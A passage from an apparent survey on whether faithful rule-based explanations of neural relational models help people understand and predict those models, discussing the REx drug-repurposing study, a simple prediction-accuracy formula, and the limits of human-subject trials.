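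Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, trained a system called REx to prefer specific paths over vague ones. For example, "sunitinib is a cancer drug, and renal cancer is a cancer" is correct but gives a scientist very little information. REx gets a higher reward for paths through entities with few links. Two life-sciences graduates rated the quality of ten REx explanations from 1 to 5, alongside explanations from an earlier system. REx received higher ratings in all ten cases.

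This is a small preference study with two raters and ten cases. The ratings concern plausibility, as does the expert's relevance ranking used to choose explanations for deep relational machines. The paper also uses "fidelity" to mean that a path connects the drug to the disease, but such a path isn't necessarily why a model made its prediction.

### Which outcomes faithfulness can improve

A rule is unlikely to be easier to understand just because it is faithful to the network. People can apply the grandparent rule just as easily whether the network uses it or relies on surnames instead. The student experiments suggest that using familiar predicates and avoiding recursion matter more for understanding.

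Predicting the model is where faithfulness should help most. Suppose a user applies a rule correctly with probability a, and the rule agrees with the model with probability f. If the two kinds of error are independent and every answer is yes or no, the user predicts the model correctly with probability

```
a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)
```

With a = 0.75, roughly the share of questions that students got right after seeing Metagol's rules, increasing faithfulness f from 0.8 to 1 raises prediction accuracy from 65% to 75%. With a = 0.95, the same change raises it from 77% to 95%. If users apply the rule no better than chance (a = 0.5), faithfulness makes no difference to prediction accuracy.

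The form of rules can affect how well people understand them. In a 2016 experiment that Muggleton and colleagues describe, people answered questions about a classifier's behaviour faster and more accurately when it consisted of separate rules than when its rules formed an ordered list. The rules were the model in both cases, so faithfulness can't explain the difference. These rules did not involve relations, and none of the human trials described above asked people to predict the behaviour of a neural relational model.

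People need more than faithful explanations to make better decisions. A faithful explanation can show that a model uses a false rule, such as the earlier one that overlooks half-brothers, but the expert still has to notice that the rule is false. Ai and colleagues mention research showing that people can rely too heavily on explanations from inaccurate systems.

The Island Game comes closest to testing decisions, but it measured how well people played after the explanations were removed. A doctor or drug researcher would usually see the prediction and the rule while deciding. The concept-correction experiments described earlier don't test this either, because the researchers made the corrections themselves. A direct test would give some users a sound rule and others an equally plausible but unfaithful one, and include cases where the model is wrong.
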